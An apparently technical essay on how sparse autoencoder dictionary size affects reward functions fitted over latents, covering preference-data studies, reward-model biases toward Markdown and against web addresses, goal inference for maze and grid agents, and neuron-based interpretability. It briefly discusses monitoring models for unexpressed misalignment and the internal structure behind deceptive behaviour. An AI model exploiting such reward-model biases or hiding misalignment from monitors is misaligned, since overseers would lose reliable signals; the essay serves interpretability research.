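The best number of latents probably still varies between datasets. Community Alignment was built by prompting one model for four answers with diverse values. In that dataset, 31 of the 32 latents had reliable descriptions and 29 of those predicted choices, so a larger dictionary might find more. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, only 16 latents had reliable descriptions and 7 of those predicted choices.

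The PKU-SafeRLHF dictionary also has two latents with almost the same description, fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing. One lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points and the other by 21. A third latent, for advice on getting away with wrongdoing, lowers it by 30 points. All three may reflect a single dislike of harmful help among the annotators, listed three times with different strengths.

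### What splitting would do to the estimated effects

Movva and colleagues estimate each latent's effect in a separate regression that controls only for the difference in length. Similar latents therefore don't split the weight between them, and no penalty shrinks the effects of rare ones towards zero. But the effects can't simply be added together to make a reward function, because a response that activated all three harm latents would be penalised three times for the same fault.

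Splitting could still hide a preference because Movva and colleagues correct their significance tests for the number of latents. With about 32 latents, an effect must be at least roughly 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant. Suppose a broad latent has an effect six standard errors from zero, then splits into four equally common latents that each affect choices just as much. Each has a quarter of the data, so its standard error doubles, its effect is three standard errors from zero, and it fails the test. The larger dictionary would also raise the threshold.

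Their ranking of latents has a similar bias. It uses coefficients scaled by each latent's standard deviation, and in this example the split would roughly halve them. The estimated change in win rate avoids this bias because it compares only pairs in which the latent is active.

A latent can also be broader than the preference it is used to describe. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability win 34 points less often. About three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators are indifferent to the environment. In their examples, people ask for an outfit for a formal event or help building a website, and sustainability has little to do with the request. The annotators seem to dislike irrelevant advice. A larger dictionary might not separate relevant from irrelevant mentions of sustainability,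 because relevance depends on the prompt and the SAE's input contains only the responses.

One experiment suggests that a single latent at this granularity can be used to find enough harmful labels to change what a reward model learns. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, even when the request is toxic. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal latent was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, without a clear loss on other skills.

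Movva and colleagues also fitted weights for individual annotators. The largest disagreement was about formatting. Most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Each person contributed at most 16 conversations, so the fit needed a penalty, which pulled each person's weight towards the average annotator's instead of towards zero. Someone with little data therefore looks typical, whereas the agent looked indifferent to green gems.

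### Specific features and general principles

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a method from Findeis and colleagues, describes preference data without an SAE. It prompts a language model to propose principles that could explain individual choices, then clusters and ranks the proposals into a short list. The user sets the length of the list, so ICAI also involves a choice of granularity.

In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, ICAI's principles tended to be general, such as one for LMArena that a response should address the request with creativity and clarity. The SAE found more specific properties, such as Markdown formatting on LMArena and luxury recommendations in Community Alignment. ICAI missed both, as well as LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. This may be partly because its clustering merges similar proposals.

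The comparison used ten properties from each method on each of five datasets. In separate regressions, 43 of the 50 latents significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 ICAI principles. In a combined regression, the numbers fell to 34 and 21. Few of the general principles should have remained significant if they had only summarised the specific latents, so the broad and narrow descriptions each seem to contain information that the other lacks.

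PKU-SafeRLHF is the exception to the SAE's advantage. Each method had eight significant properties when analysed separately, but in the joint regression all eight of ICAI's remained significant and only four of the SAE's did. The near-duplicate latents come from this dataset, and duplicates lose significance in a joint regression because neither adds much once the other is included. The SAE may therefore have done worse here partly because it split one concern too finely.

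### Reward models built from latents

SARM, Zhang and colleagues' reward model, scores a response by a weighted sum of SAE latents. It runs the prompt and response through the first half of a Llama 3 language model and passes the last token's activation to the SAE encoder. The main versions have 49,152 or 65,536 latents, depending on the size of the language model. Zhang and colleagues trained the SAE on web text and froze its encoder, then trained the reward weights and the language-model layers below the SAE on 80,000 preference pairs.

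SARM spreads its penalty for wrongdoing over many latents. The published examples include separate latents for offensive language, harmful advice, violent crime, instructions for illegal acts, and the risks of getting caught. Their weights range from −0.00055 for the instructions to −0.00089 for the risks.

A latent's contribution to the score depends on its activity as well as its weight, and several of these latents may fire on the same response, so the weights alone do not show that SARM penalises instructions for fraud less than talk of getting caught. The latents' descriptions are also imprecise. For example, the texts that activate the "offensive language" latent include advice on using aliases to keep a low profile.

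Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing one weight has a limited effect. They multiplied the weight of the latent most closely associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. Because the score is linear in the latents, it had to change wherever this latent was active, but the test showed that the latent had little influence on the other responses. Someone who wanted SARM to be stricter about wrongdoing in general would probably have to change many weights.

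*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects latents before fitting a reward. Using existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, it compares how often each latent fires on preferred and rejected responses. It keeps the 128 latents most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones.

This selection is sensitive to splitting. Suppose a broad latent fires on 60% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, a difference of 40 points. If it splits into three narrower latents in the same 70:25:5 ratio as the gems, their differences are 28, 10 and 2 points. The selection could then exclude the rarest latent before the reward model is fitted.

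The next step partly compensates for splitting. Liu and colleagues take the inner product of the network's activation with each selected decoder direction, instead of using the latents' activity. In the earlier example, a red gem has an inner product of 1.41 with the red-gem latent's direction, and a gem of any other colour has 0.71 because it shares the "gem" component. A yellow gem would therefore have a positive inner product with the red-gem, blue-gem and green-gem directions even if none of those latents fired.

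Absorption should do less damage for the same reason. The latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short", but the activation still contained the S direction, so an inner product would detect it. But the inner product with the red-gem direction no longer indicates only red gems. A small neural network then turns the 256 inner products into a score, so no latent has a single reward weight that an investigator could read.

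Inner products predicted preferences about two percentage points more accurately than latent activity did on three datasets about truthfulness and safety. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the limited information that a few active latents can carry. But random directions were about as accurate as latent activity (93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, compared with 92.4%, 88.4% and 91.4%), so high accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen latents correspond to the reasons behind people's preferences.

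### One bias spread over many latents

Other researchers start with a finished reward model and look for latents that change its score. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) studied a model with seven billion parameters, using SAEs with about 32,000 latents at each of six layers. Riggs turned off one or a few latents at a time and measured the effect on the score, without fitting reward weights.

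The model gives low scores to answers that contain web addresses. Separate latents respond to "https", slashes, full stops and endings such as "com", and many of their directions are similar. Turning off the five most influential latents didn't remove the whole penalty. An investigator who found only the "https" latent would greatly underestimate the penalty.

The penalty for repeated text was also spread across latents. Turning off one latent removed only part of it, and turning off a second, which fires on punctuation after a repetition, removed more. The cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.14, so the threshold of 0.7 used for SAE stitching on GPT-2 would not have linked them. They may still belong together because of their effect on the score.

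The annotators' choices explain at least the direction of the web-address penalty. In the training data, one commenter on the study found 940 pairs where only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 where only the preferred response did. The reward model seems to have learned a real tendency with many exceptions, so even a perfect description of its score would not fully describe what the annotators wanted.

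In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward models' bias towards Markdown, the markup used for headings, lists and bold text. They created 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with Markdown and one without. From the first ten layers, they selected ten latents whose activity rose strongly and consistently with Markdown, then turned them off while the reward models scored other responses.

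Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points when the right answer did, because the models could no longer benefit from their bias toward better formatting. It fell by 1 point when both answers had the same formatting.

Ten latents don't seem to contain the whole bias. Sun and colleagues turned off between 5 and 50 latents in one model, and accuracies on the different kinds of comparison moved closer together as the number increased. Average accuracy was highest at 30. One of the latents they describe fires on bold text, another on double asterisks in almost any context, and another on headings and code blocks.

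Splitting may explain some of this variety, but each layer has its own SAE, so latents from different layers can also represent the same marker. Comparing a smaller and a larger dictionary at the same layer would help separate these explanations. Sun and colleagues used the Llama Scope SAE collection, which has dictionaries of about 32,000 and 131,000 latents, but they chose only the larger ones for their finer resolution.

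### How often researchers compare dictionary sizes

The studies differ in what they fit and in whose preferences the results describe:

| Study | Method | Source of preferences | Dictionary size | Comparison of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Logistic regression | Choices in seven datasets | 32 | Informal, without figures |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear reward model | 80,000 preference pairs | 49,152 or 65,536 | Benchmark scores for five sizes |
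| Liu and colleagues | Small neural network on inner products | Pairs about truthfulness and safety | Existing SAEs, 256 latents selected | Only the number selected |
| Sun and colleagues | Turning latents off | Existing reward models | About 131,000 per layer in the main tests | None |
| Riggs | Turning latents off | One existing reward model | About 32,000 per layer | None |

Zhang and colleagues compared dictionaries of between 24,576 and 98,304 latents in the smaller version of SARM. Overall scores on RewardBench 2 were 63.0, 62.6, 62.5, 63.9 and 62.9, from the smallest dictionary to the largest. The scores varied by only 1.4 points and showed no clear trend with size.

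The last result matches the result for an SAE at a different layer on every score except safety, where the two differ by 0.05 points, so one of them may be a copying error. Without the last result, the comparison still covers a threefold increase in dictionary size.

As in the gem example, stable scores don't imply stable weights. In SARM, training also changes the layers below the SAE, which may adapt to the dictionary they feed into. Each dictionary size therefore produces a somewhat different reward model, and a comparison of weights would have to allow for that.

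Reward weights fitted over two dictionaries also can't be compared latent by latent, because the dictionaries have different latents. Movva and colleagues had this problem when comparing datasets, since each had its own SAE. They chose 12 properties and had a language model judge which response in a pair showed more of each, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. On this common scale, some preferences were opposite. Flippant jokes, for example, helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An investigator could use the same approach to check whether rewards fitted at two dictionary sizes respond equally to a property such as refusal.

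### Game-playing agents and robots

The preferences discussed so far belong to people, or to models trained to predict people's choices. Reading an agent's goal would require latents from the agent's own network and a reward fitted to its behaviour. Recent SAE studies of agents use such latents but don't fit a reward.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* describes an agent that sorts coloured shapes into four buckets. In each episode, one of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the two rules assign every shape to different buckets. The only feedback the agent gets is whether the game accepts its moves. It usually tries one rule first, then switches to the other if the game rejects the move.

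One of its latents fires at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. The game accepts this move about half the time, because it is correct under only one of the rules. Another latent fires when the agent successfully puts a square in bucket 2. Both latents combine a shape with a bucket, which seems appropriate because the hidden rules do too. So composition doesn't always produce a description too narrow for the agent's behaviour.

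The circle latent illustrates the difference between describing a policy and describing a goal. The agent often puts circles in bucket 1, so a reward fitted over this latent might give it a positive weight. An investigator might then conclude that the agent wants circles in bucket 1. A better explanation is that it wants to clear the board with few rejected moves, and tries bucket 1 partly to find out which rule applies. The agent stops following the first rule after a rejection, which supports this explanation.

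The same limitation applies to inferring the agent's goal from the SAE's extra output, which predicts action scores. An agent may choose an action because it values the immediate result or because the action helps it achieve something later, and the output's coefficients don't distinguish between these reasons.

The study's measure of how well latents match concepts also reveals little about splitting. For each concept, the researchers select every latent that meets a precision threshold and count the concept as detected if any of them fires. At a threshold of 0.8, the selected latents detect every bucket choice. But when at least one latent in a bucket's group fires, the agent has chosen that bucket only 51% of the time on average, because the latents' false positives add up. The researchers acknowledge that grouping can hide redundancy, so a concept could be spread over many latents and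 still score well.

The robot study by Ahmed and colleagues comes closer to showing causation, because steering individual latents changed how the arm moved. But a latent that makes an arm move left may be useful for many goals. To infer a policy's goal, an investigator would also need to know which outcomes the policy brings about when the required movements change.

Beigi and colleagues fit a reward to behaviour, but their latents come from the network that reconstructs the reward, not from the agent. There seems to be no published study that fits a reward to an agent's behaviour over its own latents and repeats the fit at several dictionary sizes. We therefore don't know how large the weight differences in the gem example would be for a real agent, or whether rewards fitted at different sizes would differ for objects the agent has never encountered.

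The shape-sorting game would be a relatively easy place to test this. The agent's network is small, with activations of only 256 coordinates, and the researchers know both the hidden rules and the reward used in training. They could train several SAEs of different sizes on the same activations, then use the same episodes to fit a reward over each SAE's latents. If the larger dictionaries made the agent appear to favour particular shapes or buckets, its behaviour under the two rules could show whether it did.

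## What evidence could select a granularity

Fitting a reward over several dictionaries would show how much an agent's apparent goal changes with dictionary size, but not which version of the goal to believe. The agent's ordinary behaviour often can't settle this, because reward functions that explain the same trajectories equally well can still assign different values to a yellow gem.

### What behaviour leaves open

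Behaviour can narrow down an agent's possible rewards without singling one out, a problem known in inverse reinforcement learning as partial identifiability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises the remaining ambiguity under three standard models of how an agent's reward leads to its actions. In one model the agent acts optimally, and in the other two it acts somewhat randomly but favours actions with better results. Skalse and Abate point out that the ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to imitate the agent, but a great deal to someone who wants to know what it is trying to achieve.

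Suppose every trajectory in a maze runs from the same entrance to the same exit, and the reward is changed by adding 1 for each step closer to the exit and subtracting 1 for each step further away. On any route, these changes add up to the distance between entrance and exit, so they raise the reward of every trajectory by the same amount. That constant cancels out of the maximum-entropy formula, so no number of recorded trajectories can determine the weight of a latent for approaching the exit.

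Features that always occur together are just as hard to separate. When researchers trained agents to reach a yellow line, "yellow" and "line" were both present at every success. If each has an activity of 1 at the line, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Ridge regression still gives each a weight, 0.49 after 100 visits with a penalty of 5. It divides the reward evenly because that minimises the penalty, even though the agent may care about only one feature.

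A dictionary that contains both a gem latent and an exact split of it into colours has the same problem. For any number $a$,

$$w_{\text{gem}}\,z_{\text{gem}} + \sum_c w_c\, z_c \;=\; (w_{\text{gem}} - a)\,z_{\text{gem}} + \sum_c (w_c + a)\, z_c .$$

So a weight of 1 on "gem" and 0 on every colour gives each gem in the data the same reward as 0 on "gem" and 1 on every colour. But if a yellow gem activates only the gem latent, the first set of weights gives it a reward of 1 and the second gives it 0. The investigator can't use the existing data to choose between these predictions without relying on prior assumptions.

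The behavioural model may also be misspecified. Suppose an agent wants all gems equally but sees green poorly, so it walks past half the green gems. An investigator who assumes it sees perfectly will infer a lower reward for green gems and might wrongly take this as evidence for dividing the gem latent by colour. Skalse and Abate discuss experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which misspecified models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

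### Reporting a range of rewards

An investigator who can't remove the ambiguity can at least report it. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. It pairs completions from an ordinary model with completions from a version trained to be less toxic, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a linear reward that favours the trained version's completions. It estimates a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the reward's weights that combines the data with a prior, rather than a single set of weights.

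In the gem example, a posterior would keep readers from concluding that the agent cares about half as much for green gems as for red ones, because it would show how uncertain the green weight is. The ridge penalty of 5 corresponds to a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 5. Under those assumptions, the green weight has a posterior mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, while the red weight has a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.26.

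Bou and colleagues processed their data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and the posterior narrowed each time. When they trained language models on the recovered rewards, the first round's reward led to incoherent fragments that avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier's reward had. This is decent evidence that the later rewards captured enough of the original to be useful.

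The narrowing of the posterior is weaker evidence that the ambiguity is gone. On one model, five rounds of inference gave a far narrower posterior than a single round did, but accuracy on pairs was about the same (75% and 76%). If both runs used the same data, exact Bayesian inference would have produced the same posterior for each, so some of the narrowing may come from the approximation.

That approximation gives each weight its own Gaussian and ignores correlations between weights, which hides the ambiguity between features that occur together. In the yellow line example, with the same prior and noise variances, the correct standard deviation for each weight after 100 visits is 0.72, because the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. The best uncorrelated approximation, by the criterion that Bou and colleagues use, gives 0.22. After 1,000 visits, the correct figure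 is 0.71 and the approximate one is 0.07. An investigator could therefore see the approximate posterior narrow each round without learning whether the agent wants "yellow" or "line".

Their features are averages of the language model's internal states and stay fixed during the analysis. The posterior therefore covers uncertainty about the weights but not about which features to use, so it can't be used on its own to compare dictionaries.

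### One weight or three

Bayesian model comparison scores each model by the probability it assigns to the data, averaged over its prior on the weights. A model with more weights can match more patterns, but it spreads its probability over them. Extra weights therefore improve the score only if they improve the fit enough to make up for this spreading.

In the gem example, the investigator can compare a model with one weight for all gems and a model with a separate weight for each colour. Consider a group of $n$ gems that share a weight, with rewards that sum to $S$ and squared rewards that sum to $Q$. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 5, averaging over the weight gives

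$$-\log p = \frac{n}{2}\log(10\pi) + \frac12 \log\Big(1+\frac{n}{5}\Big) + \frac{1}{10}\Big(Q - \frac{S^2}{n+5}\Big).$$

A model's total is the sum over its groups. The first term adds up to the same amount however the gems are grouped, so we can drop it. The second term penalizes flexibility, and the third measures how badly the model fits. The table lists both in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probability, and lower totals are better.

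| Agent wants | Model | Flexibility | Misfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gems | One weight | 1.52 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| All gems | Three weights | 2.60 | 1.13 | 3.73 |
| Only red gems | One weight | 1.52 | 2.33 | 3.86 |
| Only red gems | Three weights | 2.60 | 0.47 | 3.06 |

The comparison gives the correct result both times. It favours the single weight by 1.7 nats when the agent wants all gems, and three weights by 0.8 nats when it wants only red ones. But these are odds of only about 5.6 to 1 and 2.2 to 1, so an investigator who began with a firm view would have little reason to change it.

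More data helps, but more for the second agent than for the first. With ten times as many gems of each colour, the single weight's advantage for the first agent grows to only 3.9 nats, while the advantage of three weights for the second grows to 17.8. Evidence against a model that is too coarse grows in proportion to the amount of data, but evidence against one that is too fine grows only with the logarithm of that amount, because a fine model with plenty of data can learn three equal weights.

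The result also depends on the prior. If the investigator raises the prior variance from 1 to 10 to allow larger weights, the comparison favours the single weight by 0.9 nats, even for the agent that wants only red gems. The three-weight model then spreads its probability over a much larger range of possible weights, most of which fit badly. The prior variance also depends on how the investigator scales the latents, so the choice of scale can affect the result.

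Rare exceptions are easy to miss for the same reason. Suppose the agent wants red and blue gems but not green ones, and the prior variance is 1 again. The comparison favours one weight over three by about 1.1 nats, because five green gems don't provide enough evidence to justify the extra weights. A model with one weight for red and blue and another for green beats the single weight by 0.1 nats. Similarly, the best model of the agent that wants only red gems uses one weight for red and one for everything else.

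Neither of those models matches either dictionary, since the small dictionary has only "gem" and the large one has all three colours. Three colours can be grouped in five ways and ten colours in 115,975, but training SAEs of different sizes produces only a few of these groupings. An investigator would do better to start from a fine dictionary and let latents share weights where the data support it, much as Yan and Bien do with adjectives.

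A clear result from the comparison can support the claim that the agent values red, blue and green gems equally. Extending this claim to the yellow gem requires also assuming that the agent treats yellow like the other three colours.

### The shortest description of the activations

A difference in log probability is also a difference in message length. The 1.7 nats in favour of a single weight mean that sending the list of rewards would take about 2.5 fewer bits with that model. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply this idea to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. They propose choosing the SAE that lets someone transmit a network's activations in the fewest bits at a fixed reconstruction error, and they call it an MDL-SAE, after minimum description length.

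A message has to state which latents are active and how strongly. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each activity value, the length per input is at most roughly

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A larger dictionary can reduce L0, but it takes more bits to identify each active latent. For one GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the raw activations. A dictionary with one entry for every possible input of 128 tokens would need about 2,000 bits by the same formula, even though only one latent would be active at a time. So unlike a sparsity penalty, description length doesn't always favour a finer dictionary.

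When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, the SAE that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, and denser ones had latents resembling small fragments. Strokes seem like the natural parts of a digit, but this result comes from one simple dataset.

Their analysis of feature splitting uses two properties, $A$ and $B$, that are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have one latent per property, or it can have three latents that never fire together, for "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both". The second dictionary always has a lower L0, by the probability that both properties are present. Let $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the number of bits needed, on average, to report whether something with probability $p$ has happened. The description lengths are then

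$$\underbrace{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}_{\text{two latents}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})}_{\text{three latents}},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability of both together. If the properties are independent or only weakly correlated, two latents give the shorter description. If they are strongly correlated, three do. When each property is present on 10% of inputs, the formulas put the boundary at a correlation of about 0.16. Both properties then occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, compared with 1% if they were independent.

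This rule would discourage a "blue square" latent when colour and shape vary independently, which is an improvement over sparsity. It is less helpful with parents and children. Suppose 10% of inputs contain a gem, with red, blue and green in the usual proportions of 70:25:5, and all latents have constant activity so that only their presence needs reporting. The bits per input are:

| Code | Bits per input |
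|---|---|
| One latent per colour of gem | 0.580 |
| "Gem" plus three colours, each reported separately | 1.049 |
| "Gem" first, then its colour only if there is a gem | 0.577 |

If the message encodes every latent separately, a dictionary that keeps the general gem latent needs almost twice as many bits as one that drops it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest hierarchical codes, which encode a child latent only when its parent is active. They show that such a code is always shorter for a pair like "animal" and "bird". It is also shorter for gems, but only by 0.003 bits, or about 0.6%. Imprecise estimates of the probabilities or activity values could easily hide a difference that small.

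The criterion compares SAEs with equal reconstruction error. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied, error fell by more than half from the smallest to the largest, so an investigator would have to train a new set.

The main difficulty is that none of these calculations involves the agent's reward. An agent that wants every gem and an agent that wants only red ones could have identical activations when they see a gem, and would then have the same shortest description. Colour may be worth encoding because the agent uses it to recognise landmarks, or just because it varies a lot in the images. Description length can help an investigator avoid a dictionary with needless combinations, but choosing between "gem" and "red gem" in a reward function requires evidence about what the agent pursues.

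### Situations that separate the colours

The most direct evidence comes from situations where the candidate descriptions predict different behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Cao and colleagues (2021) that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity of the reward. In the gem example, the obvious test is to show the agent a yellow gem. Before the test, the investigator should calculate what each fitted reward predicts, because the latents' descriptions don't determine those predictions.

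Designed tests can also produce evidence much faster than waiting for rare events. Suppose the agent chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the investigator wants to know whether a green gem is worth 1 to it or 0. Offered a green gem or an empty cell, the agent takes the gem 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 50% of the time if it is worth 0. If green gems are worth 1, each choice adds 0.11 nats of evidence on average, so about 27 choices give odds of 20 to 1. In the original maze, where one gem in twenty is green, the agent would have to meet about 540 gems to encounter 27 green ones. Offering it red gems instead would add no evidence, because both descriptions assign them the same reward.

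How hard each object is to reach also matters. If a red gem and a green gem are equally close, even an agent that values them equally has to choose one, and its choice may come from some trivial habit. The investigator learns more by moving the gems and measuring how much further the agent will go to get the red one instead of the green one.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through grids to a goal square. In some grids the agent needed a key to open a door, and it collected the key every time. In others the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3%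 of the time.

In the grids with doors, wanting keys and wanting to reach the goal explain the agent's behaviour equally well. When the door is removed, the agent usually ignores a key that would take it off its route, which shows that it mainly wants to reach the goal. It is still somewhat attracted to keys, which may be because it weakly wants them or because it sometimes thinks it needs one. Telling these apart would take another test, such as stating in the prompt that no doors are locked.

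Arghal and colleagues also note that repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Their agent made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered grids, but its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated, reflected or otherwise transformed grids without changing the difficulty. A test of gem colours could use similar transformations, so that the agent doesn't seem to dislike green just because green gems are harder to reach.

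An investigator who can design any environment could in principle identify an agent's goal completely, according to a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that Arghal and colleagues cite. The result assumes that the agent maximises a fixed utility, sees everything relevant and generalises perfectly to new environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents and look doubtful for the maze agents too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents trained in the same way except for the random seed could prefer different objects in new mazes. The investigator therefore has to test the particular agent, and even then its response to yellow gems may not predict its response to purple ones.

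### Interventions on parent and child directions

An investigator can also change the agent's activations directly. If changing the agent's representation of the gem from red to green leaves it pursuing the gem as strongly as before, the colour probably doesn't matter to its goal. This test works even if the maze contains few green gems, but it requires directions that each change only one property, which latents from a split dictionary often don't provide.

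In the earlier arithmetic, a red gem produced the activation $p + c_{\text{red}}$, and the specialised red-gem latent had the direction $d_{\text{red}} = (p + c_{\text{red}})/\sqrt2$. Steering with this latent adds equal amounts of "gem" and "red". If the investigator does this while the agent faces an empty cell, the agent would move towards the cell whether it wants any gem or only red gems.

Leask and colleagues' decomposition of latents suggests that this problem is common in language models. If a latent for Einstein shares components with latents for scientists and Germany, steering with it probably pushes the model towards those broader topics too, so the investigator can't attribute the whole effect to Einstein.

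Subtracting one child direction from another removes the part they share:

$$\sqrt2\,(d_{\text{red}} - d_{\text{green}}) = c_{\text{red}} - c_{\text{green}} .$$

Researchers can turn an agent's activation for a green gem into its activation for a red gem by adding the difference between the two. If the agent will then go further to reach the gem, colour affects how much it wants the gem. This is a fairly clean test of whether the child features should have separate weights, as long as the parent component is equally strong in both activations.

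Changing the parent without the children is harder. No combination of the three specialised directions gives $p$ alone, because any combination that includes "gem" also includes at least one colour. An equal mixture comes close, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to $p$.

With 70% of gems red, subtracting the average activation for empty cells from the average for all gems gives a direction whose cosine similarity is 0.96 with the red-gem direction and only 0.80 with $p$. An investigator could easily label this direction "gem" but mostly be steering with "red gem". Weighting each colour equally in the average would help, as would comparing red gems with other red objects.

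Chanin and colleagues tested the "short" latent after removing its "starts with S" component. A similar experiment on an agent could remove the "gem" component from a red-gem latent and check whether the rest still affected what the agent pursued.

Linear directions may also miss part of what the agent uses. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent encoded a rough map of the grid, including its own position and the goal's, in a non-linear form. Adding a single vector might not move the goal on such a map. If an intervention changes the agent's behaviour, it may have changed what the agent perceives or how it plans rather than its goal. Swapping colours at a choice between two visible gems reduces this problem, because the agent needs much the same planning either way.

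### Choosing for a purpose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using the one that suits the task. For fitted rewards, the best size can depend heavily on the task. A single weight for all gems may be enough to predict an agent's behaviour in its original maze, and the predictions will be less noisy. Someone deciding whether to put the agent in a maze full of green gems needs to know how the agent values green gems in particular.

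The investigator's task can also provide a test of the chosen granularity. If the investigator wants a warning whenever an agent pursues something harmful, they can collect known cases and count how many of them a reward over each dictionary detects. A broad latent with exceptions would do badly on this test even if its description sounded right. If the investigator wants to explain the agent to another person, they might instead prefer the shortest list of weights that still predicts the agent's behavior well in new situations.

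Some interpretability research is already moving towards specific uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break whole networks into understandable parts. It now gives more attention to monitoring models for misalignment that they don't express in words, and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. In both tasks, researchers have to act on a description of the model, so they can find out that it is too coarse or too fine.

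Choosing a dictionary by task can justify two investigators in using different ones, but conflicting predictions can't both be true. If one reward function implies that the agent will fetch a yellow gem and another implies that it won't, at least one is wrong about that agent, even if each has been useful in its own setting. Choosing by task works best when the investigator also states which situations the chosen reward function covers.

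### Using the network's own neurons

These criteria would matter less if the network came with a fixed list of units, and its neurons are one such list. Researchers adopted SAEs largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several studies from 2026 challenge that view. The studies examine neurons in MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity, to the network's running activation.

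*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that most neurons are understandable and that earlier studies had misread many of them. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Roughly 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

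*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all their effect on the model. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. These results make neurons a serious alternative to SAE latents for describing what a network responds to.

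Using neurons as the units would remove one source of disagreement, because two investigators studying the same agent would have the same list. Training a larger dictionary would not split a gem neuron. The division between neurons would also be a fact about the agent, whereas an SAE's latents partly reflect the sparsity penalty used to train it.

But a network can have finer or coarser neurons for reasons unrelated to its goal. Cammarata trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a neuron that covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If gem neurons behave the same way, a large agent and a small agent could pursue gems identically and still have different fitted rewards. With an L1 penalty, the larger agent could even appear to have no goal, because each of its neurons might fire on only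 a few gems. In that case, the agent's developer would set the granularity by choosing the size of the network.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes a later passage in which Cammarata argues that "deception" is only a useful initial frame, and that the parts behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure. That may well be true of how a network deceives people, but a reward function might need only one weight for all of those parts if the agent treats their results alike.

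An investigator still has to decide which layers to include and whether to count weak activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines this too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

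The definition matters especially for reward weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, it does one thing. But a reward function multiplies each weight by the neuron's activity, so it would give equally strong activations the same reward in a discussion of hacking and a discussion of the Bible.

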